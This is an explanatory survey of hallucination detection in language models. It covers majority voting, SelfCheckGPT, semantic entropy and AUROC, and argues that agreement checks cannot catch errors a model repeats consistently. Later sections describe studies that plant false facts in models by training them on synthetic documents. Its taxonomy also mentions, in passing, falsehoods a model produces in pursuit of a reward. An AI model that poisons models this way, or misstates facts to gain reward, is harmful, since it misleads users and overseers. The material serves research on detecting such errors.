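# Detecting errors that consistency and self-agreement checks cannot catch

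## What do consistency checks measure?

A consistency check looks for mistakes in a language model's output by putting the same question to the model several times and comparing the replies. The user trusts the answer if the replies agree, and otherwise discards it, looks it up, or passes the question to a person or a stronger model. The check is a popular defence against hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements, because it doesn't require knowing the right answer, consulting a reference work, or having access to the model's internals. However, it measures a property of the model's probabilities that is only indirectly related to truth, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will pass.

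### Sampling and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible replies to a question. Adding up the probabilities of replies that give the same answer ("Paris", "It's Paris") produces a distribution over answers. There are too many possible replies to calculate this distribution directly, but a few randomly sampled replies give an estimate of it.

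Sampling means drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 keep those probabilities at temperature 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. A consistency check cannot use greedy decoding. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) point out in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* that it returns identical samples however uncertain the model is.

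Many current models no longer let the user set the temperature. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a documentation page for programmers, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject a temperature setting, while Gemini ignores it without warning. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message showing that only the default value of 1 is allowed. Replies vary at that default, so the user can still compare answers to a repeated question, but can no longer make them vary more or less.

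*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two unfinished sentences to explain why spread among sampled answers can indicate error. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text mentioned Messi many times puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally probable, and whichever one is sampled is likely to be false. Repeated sampling from such a flat distribution gives different answers, so variation is evidence that the distribution is flat and that any single answer would be right mostly by luck. This is a good reason to distrust answers that vary, but trusting consistent answers requires the further assumption that probability concentrates on one answer only when that answer is true.

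### Voting, checking sentences, grouping meanings

Repeated sampling first became popular as a way to improve answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a few worked examples lead the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. They sampled many solutions to each problem and took a majority vote over the final answers, ignoring the reasoning. In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. Greedy decoding gave 40, because the written solution ignored the second stop. Two sampled solutions subtracted in different ways and both reached 25, the right answer. With 40 samples per problem, the vote raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model,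 from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems.

The vote works if errors scatter. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, gives the usual justification: several routes lead to the one correct answer, while faulty routes tend to end in different places. The model needn't even be right most of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the case of a model that reaches the correct answer in only 30% of samples, where the vote still recovers it as long as the other 70% spread over many wrong answers. (If 40% of the samples land on one wrong answer, the vote picks that one, and more samples only make the mistake more certain.)

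Wang and colleagues also noticed that self-agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer, correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K. They suggested using low self-agreement as a warning, a way for a model to "know when it doesn't know", so the votes they had used to choose answers could also flag doubtful ones.

Majority voting needs short answers that a program can compare. Manakul and colleagues wanted to check whole paragraphs from models that users can reach only through a text interface. SelfCheckGPT takes one main reply generated at temperature 0 and 20 samples generated from the same prompt at temperature 1, then scores each sentence of the main reply against the samples. The most accurate of the five scoring variants they tried shows a language model the sentence and one sample at a time, and asks whether the sample supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0, a no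 as 1, and an unusable answer as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If 5 of the 20 samples support a sentence about someone's birthplace and 15 do not, the sentence scores 0.75.

The test used 238 Wikipedia-style articles written by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. Annotators judged all 1,908 sentences and found only 27% accurate. Methods were scored from 0 to 100 by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores 73 on this measure, the percentage of sentences that were false. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, and the best method using GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5. This is a clear gain, but the test was unusually favourable to SelfCheckGPT because GPT-3 invented most of what it wrote, and inventions vary between samples. On the harder task of finding seriously false sentences in articles that were not entirely fabricated, SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2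 and random guessing scored 29.7.

Semantic entropy, the third method, returns to single questions and handles the problem of wording. Ten replies that all name Paris in different words look like disagreement to a program that compares strings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed to measure the spread over meanings instead, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, developed the version that most later work builds on. It goes like this:

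1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, that is, if the truth of either one guarantees the truth of the other, given the question. A second language model judges this. The first answer opens a group, and each later answer either joins a group whose first member it matches in both directions or opens a new one.
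3. Give each group a probability p and compute the entropy of the groups:

   H = −Σ p log p

A group's probability can be calculated from the model's token probabilities by adding up its members' probabilities and rescaling the totals to sum to one across groups. If the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, a discrete variant uses the group's share of the samples. Farquhar and colleagues found that this variant performs about as well.

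Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Then H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), which is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats (the nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Ten answers with the same meaning form one group with p = 1, and since ln 1 = 0 the entropy is 0. A few other splits show how the measure behaves:

| Ten answers split as | Self-agreement | Semantic entropy (nats) |
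|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| ten different answers | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The formulas for self-agreement and entropy don't include the correct answer. The two measures coincide at the top of the table, but the third and fourth rows have the same self-agreement and different entropies because entropy also depends on how the minority answers are split.

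The grouping step can err in either direction, by merging different answers or separating equivalent ones, which limits how far to trust a particular entropy score. In an example from OATML's post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which shares its title with the Oxford group's paper, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. Pishehvar and colleagues found the opposite error. Their model correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital in sample after sample but added different invented details, so the samples did not entail one another and the entropy was near its maximum. They fixed this by cutting each reply down to its bare answer before grouping.

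The other weakness is the small number of samples. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) showed in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the discrete variant with ten samples underestimates the entropy on average, because rarer answers don't turn up. An alternative answer with a 5% probability is missing from ten independent samples about 60% of the time. So an entropy of zero means that the ten samples agreed, but the model could still give a different answer if sampled again.

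### Scoring a detector

Studies of such detectors mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right answer, with ties counting half.

Suppose a model answers five questions, two wrongly and three correctly, and semantic entropy is the suspicion score. The wrong answers have entropies of 0.90 and 0.33, and the right ones have 0, 0 and 0.50. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in every pair except 0.33 and 0.50. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1. A detector that gives every answer the same score ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as random guessing.

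AUROC depends only on ranking, so users can't rely on it to choose a threshold for distrust or to estimate how many errors that threshold will miss. It also averages over whatever mix of errors the test contains, which matters a good deal for interpreting the best-known result in this field.

### Confabulations and systematic errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and simple mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on the wording instead of the meaning, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer is true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. In a separate test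 on 150 factual claims from GPT-4 biographies of 21 people, the discrete variant of semantic entropy again did better than asking the model.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" makes a narrower claim for its method than many later users have. The method targets confabulations, which the paper defines as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not, although the instructions are identical. The paper distinguishes confabulations from false beliefs that are common in the training data, falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. It says of these other errors that the method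 "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". OATML's post for practitioners also lists what semantic entropy will not catch, and recommends the method for ruling out something like a careless error.

This distinction defines confabulation by behaviour, which anyone can test by asking the question again, but it defines the other errors by their cause, which is something stable in the model, such as a learned misconception. "Systematic error" is a good name for an error with a stable cause. "Consistent error" is better reserved for a wrong answer that the model repeats with the same meaning in all or nearly all of its samples. Systematic errors are usually consistent, but a misconception might appear in only seven samples out of ten, leaving considerable entropy across the answers. Consistency checks miss consistent errors, whatever their cause.

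The AUROC of 0.790 covers both confabulations and other kinds of mistakes, because the test counted every wrong answer as an error to detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore called their figures a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations. They also argued that confabulations must be a principal category of real errors, since the trained classifier could in theory detect other kinds of mistakes and still did worse. That inference is shaky, because the classifier was a simple one and may have done worse for reasons unrelated to the mixture of errors. The researchers had also withheld the reference passages that accompany some of the questions, in order to make the problems harder and induce confabulations. The experiment does establish that in 2023-era models answering from memory, a large share of mistakes varied from sample to sample.

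### Uses in 2025 and 2026

The most direct use of these checks is abstention, where the system declines to answer when its samples disagree. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, drew five samples per question from two OpenAI and two Anthropic models and computed the entropy of the extracted answers. AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When entropy exceeded a chosen threshold, the system could abstain or ask again with an instruction to reason step by step. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, vary the prompt instead of resampling. Their system asks a question directly, asks it again broken into sub-questions, and answers "I don't know" if the two results conflict. But in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a rule that abstained unless more than half of ten samples agreed did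 worse than chance on one set of questions about images. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, describe agreement among samples as the prevailing signal for deciding whether to trust a medical answer, and warn that it cannot reveal a mistake that all the samples share.

Other systems look for agreement between different models, and evaluators now often use a panel of language models in place of human graders. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) takes the majority verdict of three models. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) averages the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, after calibrating the panel on 300 scores from human experts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) traces the appeal of panels to Condorcet's jury theorem: if every voter is right more often than chance and votes independently, adding voters makes the majority more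 accurate. *JuryProbe* (2026) does not assume that independence, and sends a panel's favourable verdicts on to evidence-based checking when the risk of a shared error looks high.

Agreement can also save money. A router lets a small, cheap model answer first and calls a large one only if the answer looks doubtful. In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025) used agreement in meaning among several small models as the signal. Their system roughly matched a 70-billion-parameter model on reading comprehension, translation and summarisation at 40% of the computing cost, but scored 75.0% against the larger model's 80.7% on trivia questions.

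An October 2026 study by Pishehvar and colleagues shows the check at its best. They routed 250 GSM8K problems between the 1-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, using the entropy of ten samples from the small model. Entropy predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871, and 0.863 on a fresh set of 150 problems. The small model alone got 37.2% of the problems right, and the large one alone got 48.4%. Sending the 56% of problems with the highest entropy to the large model raised accuracy to 52.8%, about nine points higher than sending the same number at random. This was better than using the large model alone because the small model correctly answered some problems that the large one would have got wrong.

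This result is more convincing than most because it includes a control for whether entropy only tracks how hard a question is, in which case a simpler estimate of difficulty would do. On a synthetic arithmetic test, entropy did only track difficulty: it scored 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, and a rule that just counted digits and operations scored 0.839 and 0.830. On GSM8K, the number of steps in the reference solution scored only 0.649, so entropy did carry information about the particular question there. With ten samples per problem, routing cost more than calling the large model every time. With five, the AUROC hardly changed and routing became slightly cheaper.

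Consistency checks are well suited to a 1-billion-parameter model that fails most of its word problems, because it makes many mistakes and they evidently vary. Frontier models' answers vary much less. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35–45% of questions in a large practice set for the American law school admission test, and that majority voting raised their scores by four to five percentage points. On an official test of 77 questions, frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 92–97% of questions, and GPT-5 scored 97.4% with either a single sample or a majority vote of five.

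## Why can agreement not separate a repeated error from a repeated truth?

Self-agreement and semantic entropy cannot distinguish a repeated error from a repeated truth. No other formula based only on the probabilities of the model's answers can do so either, because those probabilities do not show which answers are true.

### The equal-distribution argument

Let P be the list of probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers to a question, sorted from largest to smallest. A consistency score is a function f(P), which the user estimates from samples. Self-agreement, the largest entry in P, is one such function, and semantic entropy is another. Now take two questions:

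1. On question A, the model gives probability 0.95 to one answer and 0.05 to another. The first answer is true.
2. On question B, the model also gives 0.95 to one answer and 0.05 to another. The first answer is false.
3. The two lists are identical, so f(P) is the same for both questions, whatever f is.

Ten samples from A and ten from B may still differ by chance, but the difference is equally likely to go either way. In a test that contains only such pairs, the wrong answer is as likely as the right one to get the higher suspicion score, so the expected AUROC is 0.5. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a model answers two questions five times each and all five answers to each question share one meaning. Semantic entropy is zero for both questions, even though the answers to one of them are all wrong.

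Suppose a model's training ends in June and a company replaces its chief executive in July. The model names the old chief executive in every sample, both before and after the replacement. The answer becomes false in July, but nothing in the model changes, including its answer probabilities and its hidden states (the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer). So only evidence from outside the model could reveal the error.

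Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, put the conclusion in words: a signal from the answering model's own distribution can show how confident the model is, but not whether the confidence is warranted. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, puts it in algebra, with a stronger model O standing in for the truth. For each candidate token x, the disagreement between the model M and O is

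δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

and its average square, over tokens drawn from M, splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

The mean E[δ] equals the cross-entropy of M's predictions under O minus M's entropy. Of these quantities, a user without O can compute only M's entropy. Suppose M gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.33 nats. If O gives them the same probabilities, δ is zero for both tokens. If O gives them 0.1 and 0.9, δ has a mean of 1.76 and a variance of 1.74, but M's entropy is still 0.33.

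The effect shows up in long answers, where one false claim often follows another. In four Qwen3 models, Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. Once the model had written the first false claim, the next one followed from it fairly predictably.

### What the argument leaves open

Agreement can't separate a right answer from a wrong one when their samples have the same distribution, but it can still be good evidence if most answers with that distribution are right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. Its samples are unanimous on 800, of which 760 are right, and divided on 200, of which 80 are right. Accuracy is 84% overall and 95% on the unanimous answers. The 40 unanimous errors have the same agreement score as the 760 unanimous right answers, so no threshold on that score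 can catch the 40 without also rejecting the 760.

The proportions of repeated errors and repeated truths depend heavily on the questions. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested several detectors on questions about popular misconceptions, and semantic entropy scored an AUROC of only 0.55–0.60 across four models. They also tested P(True), the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether a given answer is true. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2, it scored 0.93–0.95 on three ordinary question sets but 0.48 on the misconceptions. P(True) doesn't depend only on the original answer distribution, because it uses a second question, but a misconception that shapes the first reply can also shape the second.

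The proof does not cover signals from outside the answer distribution. Cho and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, on the same misconception questions, and these scored 0.80–0.94. This does not contradict the proof, because two models can have the same answer distribution but different hidden states. However, the probes needed labelled examples of right and wrong answers, and the researchers fed these answers to the model instead of letting it write its own. Probes trained only on misconception questions averaged 0.39–0.66 on other question sets.

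A model may plausibly contain the right answer while repeating a wrong one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) collects cases in which Llama and Gemma models had the relevant knowledge but, under a particular prompt, gave a false answer with high probability and low semantic entropy. One of these prompts merely opened with a remark about a big school project. Signals from outside the model's own answers include a second model's opinion, retrieved documents, and respondents' predictions of one another's answers. Drazen Prelec and colleagues introduced the use of such predictions for human crowds after proving that votes and confidences alone are not enough.

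### More samples, higher temperatures

Drawing more samples makes the estimate of P more precise. Suppose a question has two options and each sample picks the right one with probability 0.4. A majority of 25 independent samples is right if at least 13 of them are, which has probability

Σ C(25, k) × 0.4^k × 0.6^(25−k), for k from 13 to 25

or about 0.15. The table compares this with a question on which the right answer has probability 0.6.

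| Samples | Majority right if p = 0.4 | Majority right if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) defines a model's majority answer as the one with the greatest total probability over all the ways of reaching it. A vote estimates that answer, and more samples remove noise from the estimate without changing the majority answer itself. Observed self-agreement approaches 0.6 in both columns, so the user sees the same 60–40 split in either case.

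*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* makes the common claim that accuracy under voting improves monotonically with the number of samples. This fails when a test includes questions on which a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.8 on 70% of two-option questions and 0.4 on the other 30%. One sample per question gives 68% accuracy. Nine samples give 76.6%, because the vote is then nearly always right on the easier questions and still sometimes right on the others. With 25 samples accuracy drops to 74.6%, and it falls towards 70% as more samples make the vote nearly always wrong on the harder questions.

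Raising the temperature makes samples vary more, but it cannot separate a wrong answer from a right one with the same probabilities, because both lose agreement at the same rate. Temperature does not change which candidate for a single token is most likely, because raising every probability to the same power preserves their order. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.99 and 0.01 at temperature 0.5, and 0.75 and 0.25 at temperature 2. So if the answer is one token long, such as the letter of an option, the same answer is most likely at every temperature, but samples are unanimous less often as the temperature rises. Ten samples all give the 0.9 answer about 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, 35% at temperature 1 and 6% at temperature 2. A mistake can therefore count as a consistent error at one temperature and not at another.

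In longer replies, temperature can change which answer is most common, because several routes can lead to the same answer. Suppose a solution can begin in three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first leads to a wrong answer while the other two lead to the right one. At temperature 1, the right answer appears 60% of the time. At temperature 0.3, the wrong answer appears 57% of the time, and greedy decoding always produces it.

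Within the usual range of settings, such reversals seem to have little net effect. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports majority-vote accuracy for a model that refines many tokens together instead of writing from left to right. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased accuracy on GSM8K from 77.1% to 78.3%, but lowered it from 40.1% to 39.5% on harder mathematics and from 59.0% to 58.7% on misconception questions. Gains and losses on individual questions could cancel in these totals. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found a clearer benefit. As temperature rose, single samples got worse but votes over many samples got better, often up to a temperature near 1. Some extra variation can therefore help when several lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, but it can't do much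 when most of them lead to the same mistake.

### Misconceptions in the training text

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied consistent errors but did not establish what causes them. They suggested two possible causes, misconceptions that are common in the training data and biases from supervised training, and proposed controlled experiments. Later experiments support the first explanation much better than the second.

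The misconception questions in the tests above come from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. It targets imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that have a high probability in the training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model only repeated "You smash a mirror", and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse, as one would expect if a closer fit to human writing reproduces more human errors.

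The questions had a selection problem. Lin and colleagues tried draft questions on GPT-3 and dropped those that it answered correctly in sample after sample, which might have left questions whose odd wording happened to confuse GPT-3. Three checks make this unlikely to be the main explanation:

- GPT-Neo and GPT-J, models that played no part in the selection, also became less truthful with size.
- Changing one to three words turned each question into ordinary trivia with the same form. On these versions the larger models did better.
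- Paraphrasing the questions hardly changed the scores.

Lin and colleagues conceded that these checks could not rule out subtler weaknesses in meaning. Their main test also used one greedy answer per question, so it did not measure agreement. Cho and colleagues' newer test partly fills that gap. In it, semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones at a rate near chance, which means that wrong answers to these questions vary about as little as right ones. Neither study traced an answer back to the training documents it came from.

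Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one condition and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would assign 50% of the probability to the correct solution. At 86 million parameters, models assigned it 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed a false rule. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast.

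When errors followed a rule, the model's preference depended on how often that rule appeared in training. With the false rule in 60% of the training examples, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. This is a good small-scale explanation of why some errors scatter and others repeat. Training removes some of the unpredictable mistakes, but a model can learn a coherent mistake as readily as the truth. There was an exception, however. When the false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, the model preferred the correct solution in 55.6% of comparisons. Krestnikov could not say which feature of the rule made the difference, and found no preference for the truth on this corpus in models below 86 million parameters.

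### Planting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted falsehoods in models that had already learned the correct facts. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported a false claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The models applied such claims in practical tasks, including writing code for a smart oven. Most claims also persisted when the model was warned about false training and told to reason from first principles, and when another model argued with it for four turns. Blatant falsehoods were more fragile. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

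In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained matched copies of each model. One copy was trained on statements naming a false capital, such as Berlin for France, and the other on the same corpus with the true capitals. After 1,000 false statements per country, eight models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8–100% of direct tests. The copies differed only in those statements, so the statements caused the preference.

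The error was less stable when the question changed. Tian and Rizoiu also asked the models yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a group of cities, then used a fixed rule to infer the capital from the answers. This method produced the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the truthfully trained copies.

These experiments show that false text can make a false answer the most likely one, which is most of what a consistent error requires, but they do not measure consistency itself. Slocum and colleagues report how often responses to various questions fit the false claim, and Tian and Rizoiu compare the probabilities of two named cities. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also reports belief rates, for models trained to accept false facts supplied in the prompt. The missing measurement matters because ten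 samples all give an answer of probability 0.99 about 90% of the time, but an answer of probability 0.95 only about 60% of the time.

### Stable errors from true text

A model can make stable errors even when its training text contains no falsehoods. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise, the attribute was random. The researchers trained models on half of these people and tested error detectors on people who were not in the training data. The detectors worked reasonably well at ρ = 0 and got much worse as ρ rose. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about such people also became less effective, and models with a billion parameters were no more resistant than models with 100 million.

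A theorem in the same paper explains why confidence fails here. It concerns kernel regression, which is simpler than a language model, and assumes that 99% of the cases in some region have the same label. Given enough data and some technical conditions, a learner that fits every training example still predicts that label for new cases in the region with confidence near 0.98. The exceptional 1% therefore get the wrong label with the same confidence as the rest get the right one. This shows how an ordinary learning process can produce the situation described in the equal-distribution argument.

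The synthetic experiment varied only ρ, so it establishes a cause, but its detectors used token probabilities, attention and hidden states instead of repeated sampling. Wang and colleagues measured self-agreement in existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, by having them answer each of a set of short factual questions ten times. Self-agreement was higher when the people, places and things in the question and answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. That is only a correlation, and well-documented subjects differ from obscure ones in other ways. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) offers a formal model of a similar shortcut, in which the candidate more frequent in training competes with the one the prompt supports.

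Errors about facts with no pattern probably behave differently. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors are likely to be confabulations because an unknown birthday gives the guesses nothing to converge on, whereas a surname can lead them all to the same answer.

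### Option order and post-training

In multiple-choice questions, a model could also favour an option because of its position. Suppose the content of a question favours the second option by 0.6 to 0.4, but a habit of choosing the first option triples that option's odds. The model then picks the first option with a probability of 0.67. Every resample shows the options in the same order, so the habit favours the first option each time, and only reordering the options would expose it. This example shows how a position preference would produce a stable error, but not how often this happens.

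The remaining possible cause is post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. If it sharpens distributions the way a low temperature does, it could make a consistency check miss an error it would otherwise have caught. Suppose a wrong answer starts with probability 0.6, the right one with 0.3 and a third with 0.1. Raising these to the fourth power and rescaling gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.94. Ten samples would then all agree about half the time, compared with less than 1% before. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* even treats this kind of concentration as desirable. Its criterion for a self-consistent model, which does not depend on correctness, is that the majority answer should keep a high probability at high temperatures.

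There is little evidence that post-training does this to factual errors, so this half of Tan and colleagues' suggestion is still a conjecture. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) sampled ten long arguments per question at temperature 0.9 and compared the values that the arguments favoured. Agreement between samples rose after alignment training, although one model, OLMo-7B, remained inconsistent. The questions were everyday dilemmas and opinion-poll items, which have no factual answer, so the finding supports the idea that post-training concentrates answers but doesn't show that it concentrates them on mistakes. A direct test would sample answers to the same factual questions before and after post-training, and count how many questions went from scattered wrong answers to a unanimous wrong answer.

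## How often are models consistently wrong, and what do detectors miss?

In tests of models from 2025 and 2026, roughly 40% to 80% of wrong answers came with high agreement. The figure depends on the model, the questions and how much agreement the researchers counted as high. A check based only on disagreement cannot find these errors, and other kinds of detector do worse on them than on other errors.

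### Counting fully consistent errors

Tan and colleagues use a strict test for consistent errors. A model answers each question once with greedy decoding. If the answer is wrong, they sample 15 more at temperature 0.5 and check whether all 16 entail one another. If even one answer differs in meaning, they classify the error as inconsistent.

A wrong answer with a probability of 0.99 at the sampling temperature passes this test about 86% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.9 passes about 21% of the time. The number of samples makes the test hard to pass, but the temperature of 0.5 makes it easier, because it concentrates probability on the most likely answer and so reduces variation between samples.

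Tan and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion) on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more, so consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. For example, if a small model makes 400 varying and 50 consistent errors, and a large one makes 100 and 50, the consistent share rises from 11% to 33% even though the large model makes fewer errors overall.

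The number of consistent errors may stay level even if the errors themselves change. A larger model could learn the right answer to some questions but repeat one wrong answer to others, where the smaller model's answers had varied. Faulty answer keys could also help keep the count level. If the reference answer is wrong and the model gives the right one in every sample, the test will record a consistent error. Such cases wouldn't become rarer as models improve. Tan and colleagues compared 300 of their automatic grader's verdicts with human annotation and found one disagreement, but that comparison would not necessarily expose a wrong reference answer.

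Some evidence from newer models suggests that the measured rate of confident errors depends heavily on scoring. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audits question-answering agents from six laboratories, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 120 of their 167 wrong answers, or 72%. A provisional review of the scoring reduced the number of wrong answers and lowered the confident share to about 50%, so the answers it cleared were disproportionately confident. Stated confidence is not self-agreement, but a faulty answer key would inflate a count of consistent errors in the same way.

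### Four kinds of detector

Tan and colleagues then compared detectors on the two kinds of error. For each model they built one set in which every wrong answer was a consistent error and another in which every wrong answer varied. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones. The detectors were the average token probability of the answer, P(True), semantic entropy over ten samples, and a small neural network used as a probe on the hidden state at the last token of the answer.

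| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ: varying errors | Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ: consistent errors | Consistent errors, four models and both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.69–0.79 |

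All figures are AUROCs. Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting varying errors, but it was no better than guessing on consistent errors.

The way the researchers chose the errors largely forces that collapse. They selected wrong answers whose samples all had the same meaning, then scored them with a measure that is zero when all samples have the same meaning. Suppose every selected error has an entropy of exactly zero, and so does a share u of the right answers. A wrong answer then ties with a share u of the right answers and looks less suspect than the rest. Ties count half, so

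AUROC = u / 2

An AUROC of 0.46 is what this formula gives if 92% of the right answers were unanimous. The lowest score in the comparison, 0.36 for a Mistral model on SciQ, corresponds to 73%. So a score below 0.5 doesn't mean that semantic entropy has learned something backwards. It means that some right answers varied and none, or almost none, of the selected wrong ones did. (Two of the eight scores were slightly above 0.5, which is possible only if some selected errors did vary when the detector took its own samples.)

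*Semantic Energy* reports that semantic entropy scored exactly 0.5 for both models and both datasets on questions where all samples shared one meaning. In some datasets, nearly half of these unanimous answers are wrong. The proposed alternative uses logits, the raw scores that a model computes before rescaling them into probabilities. Rescaling discards the overall size of the scores, which may be larger for material that appeared often in the model's training data. On the unanimous questions, this signal scored 0.59 to 0.67, which is better than chance but too low for a user to rely on.

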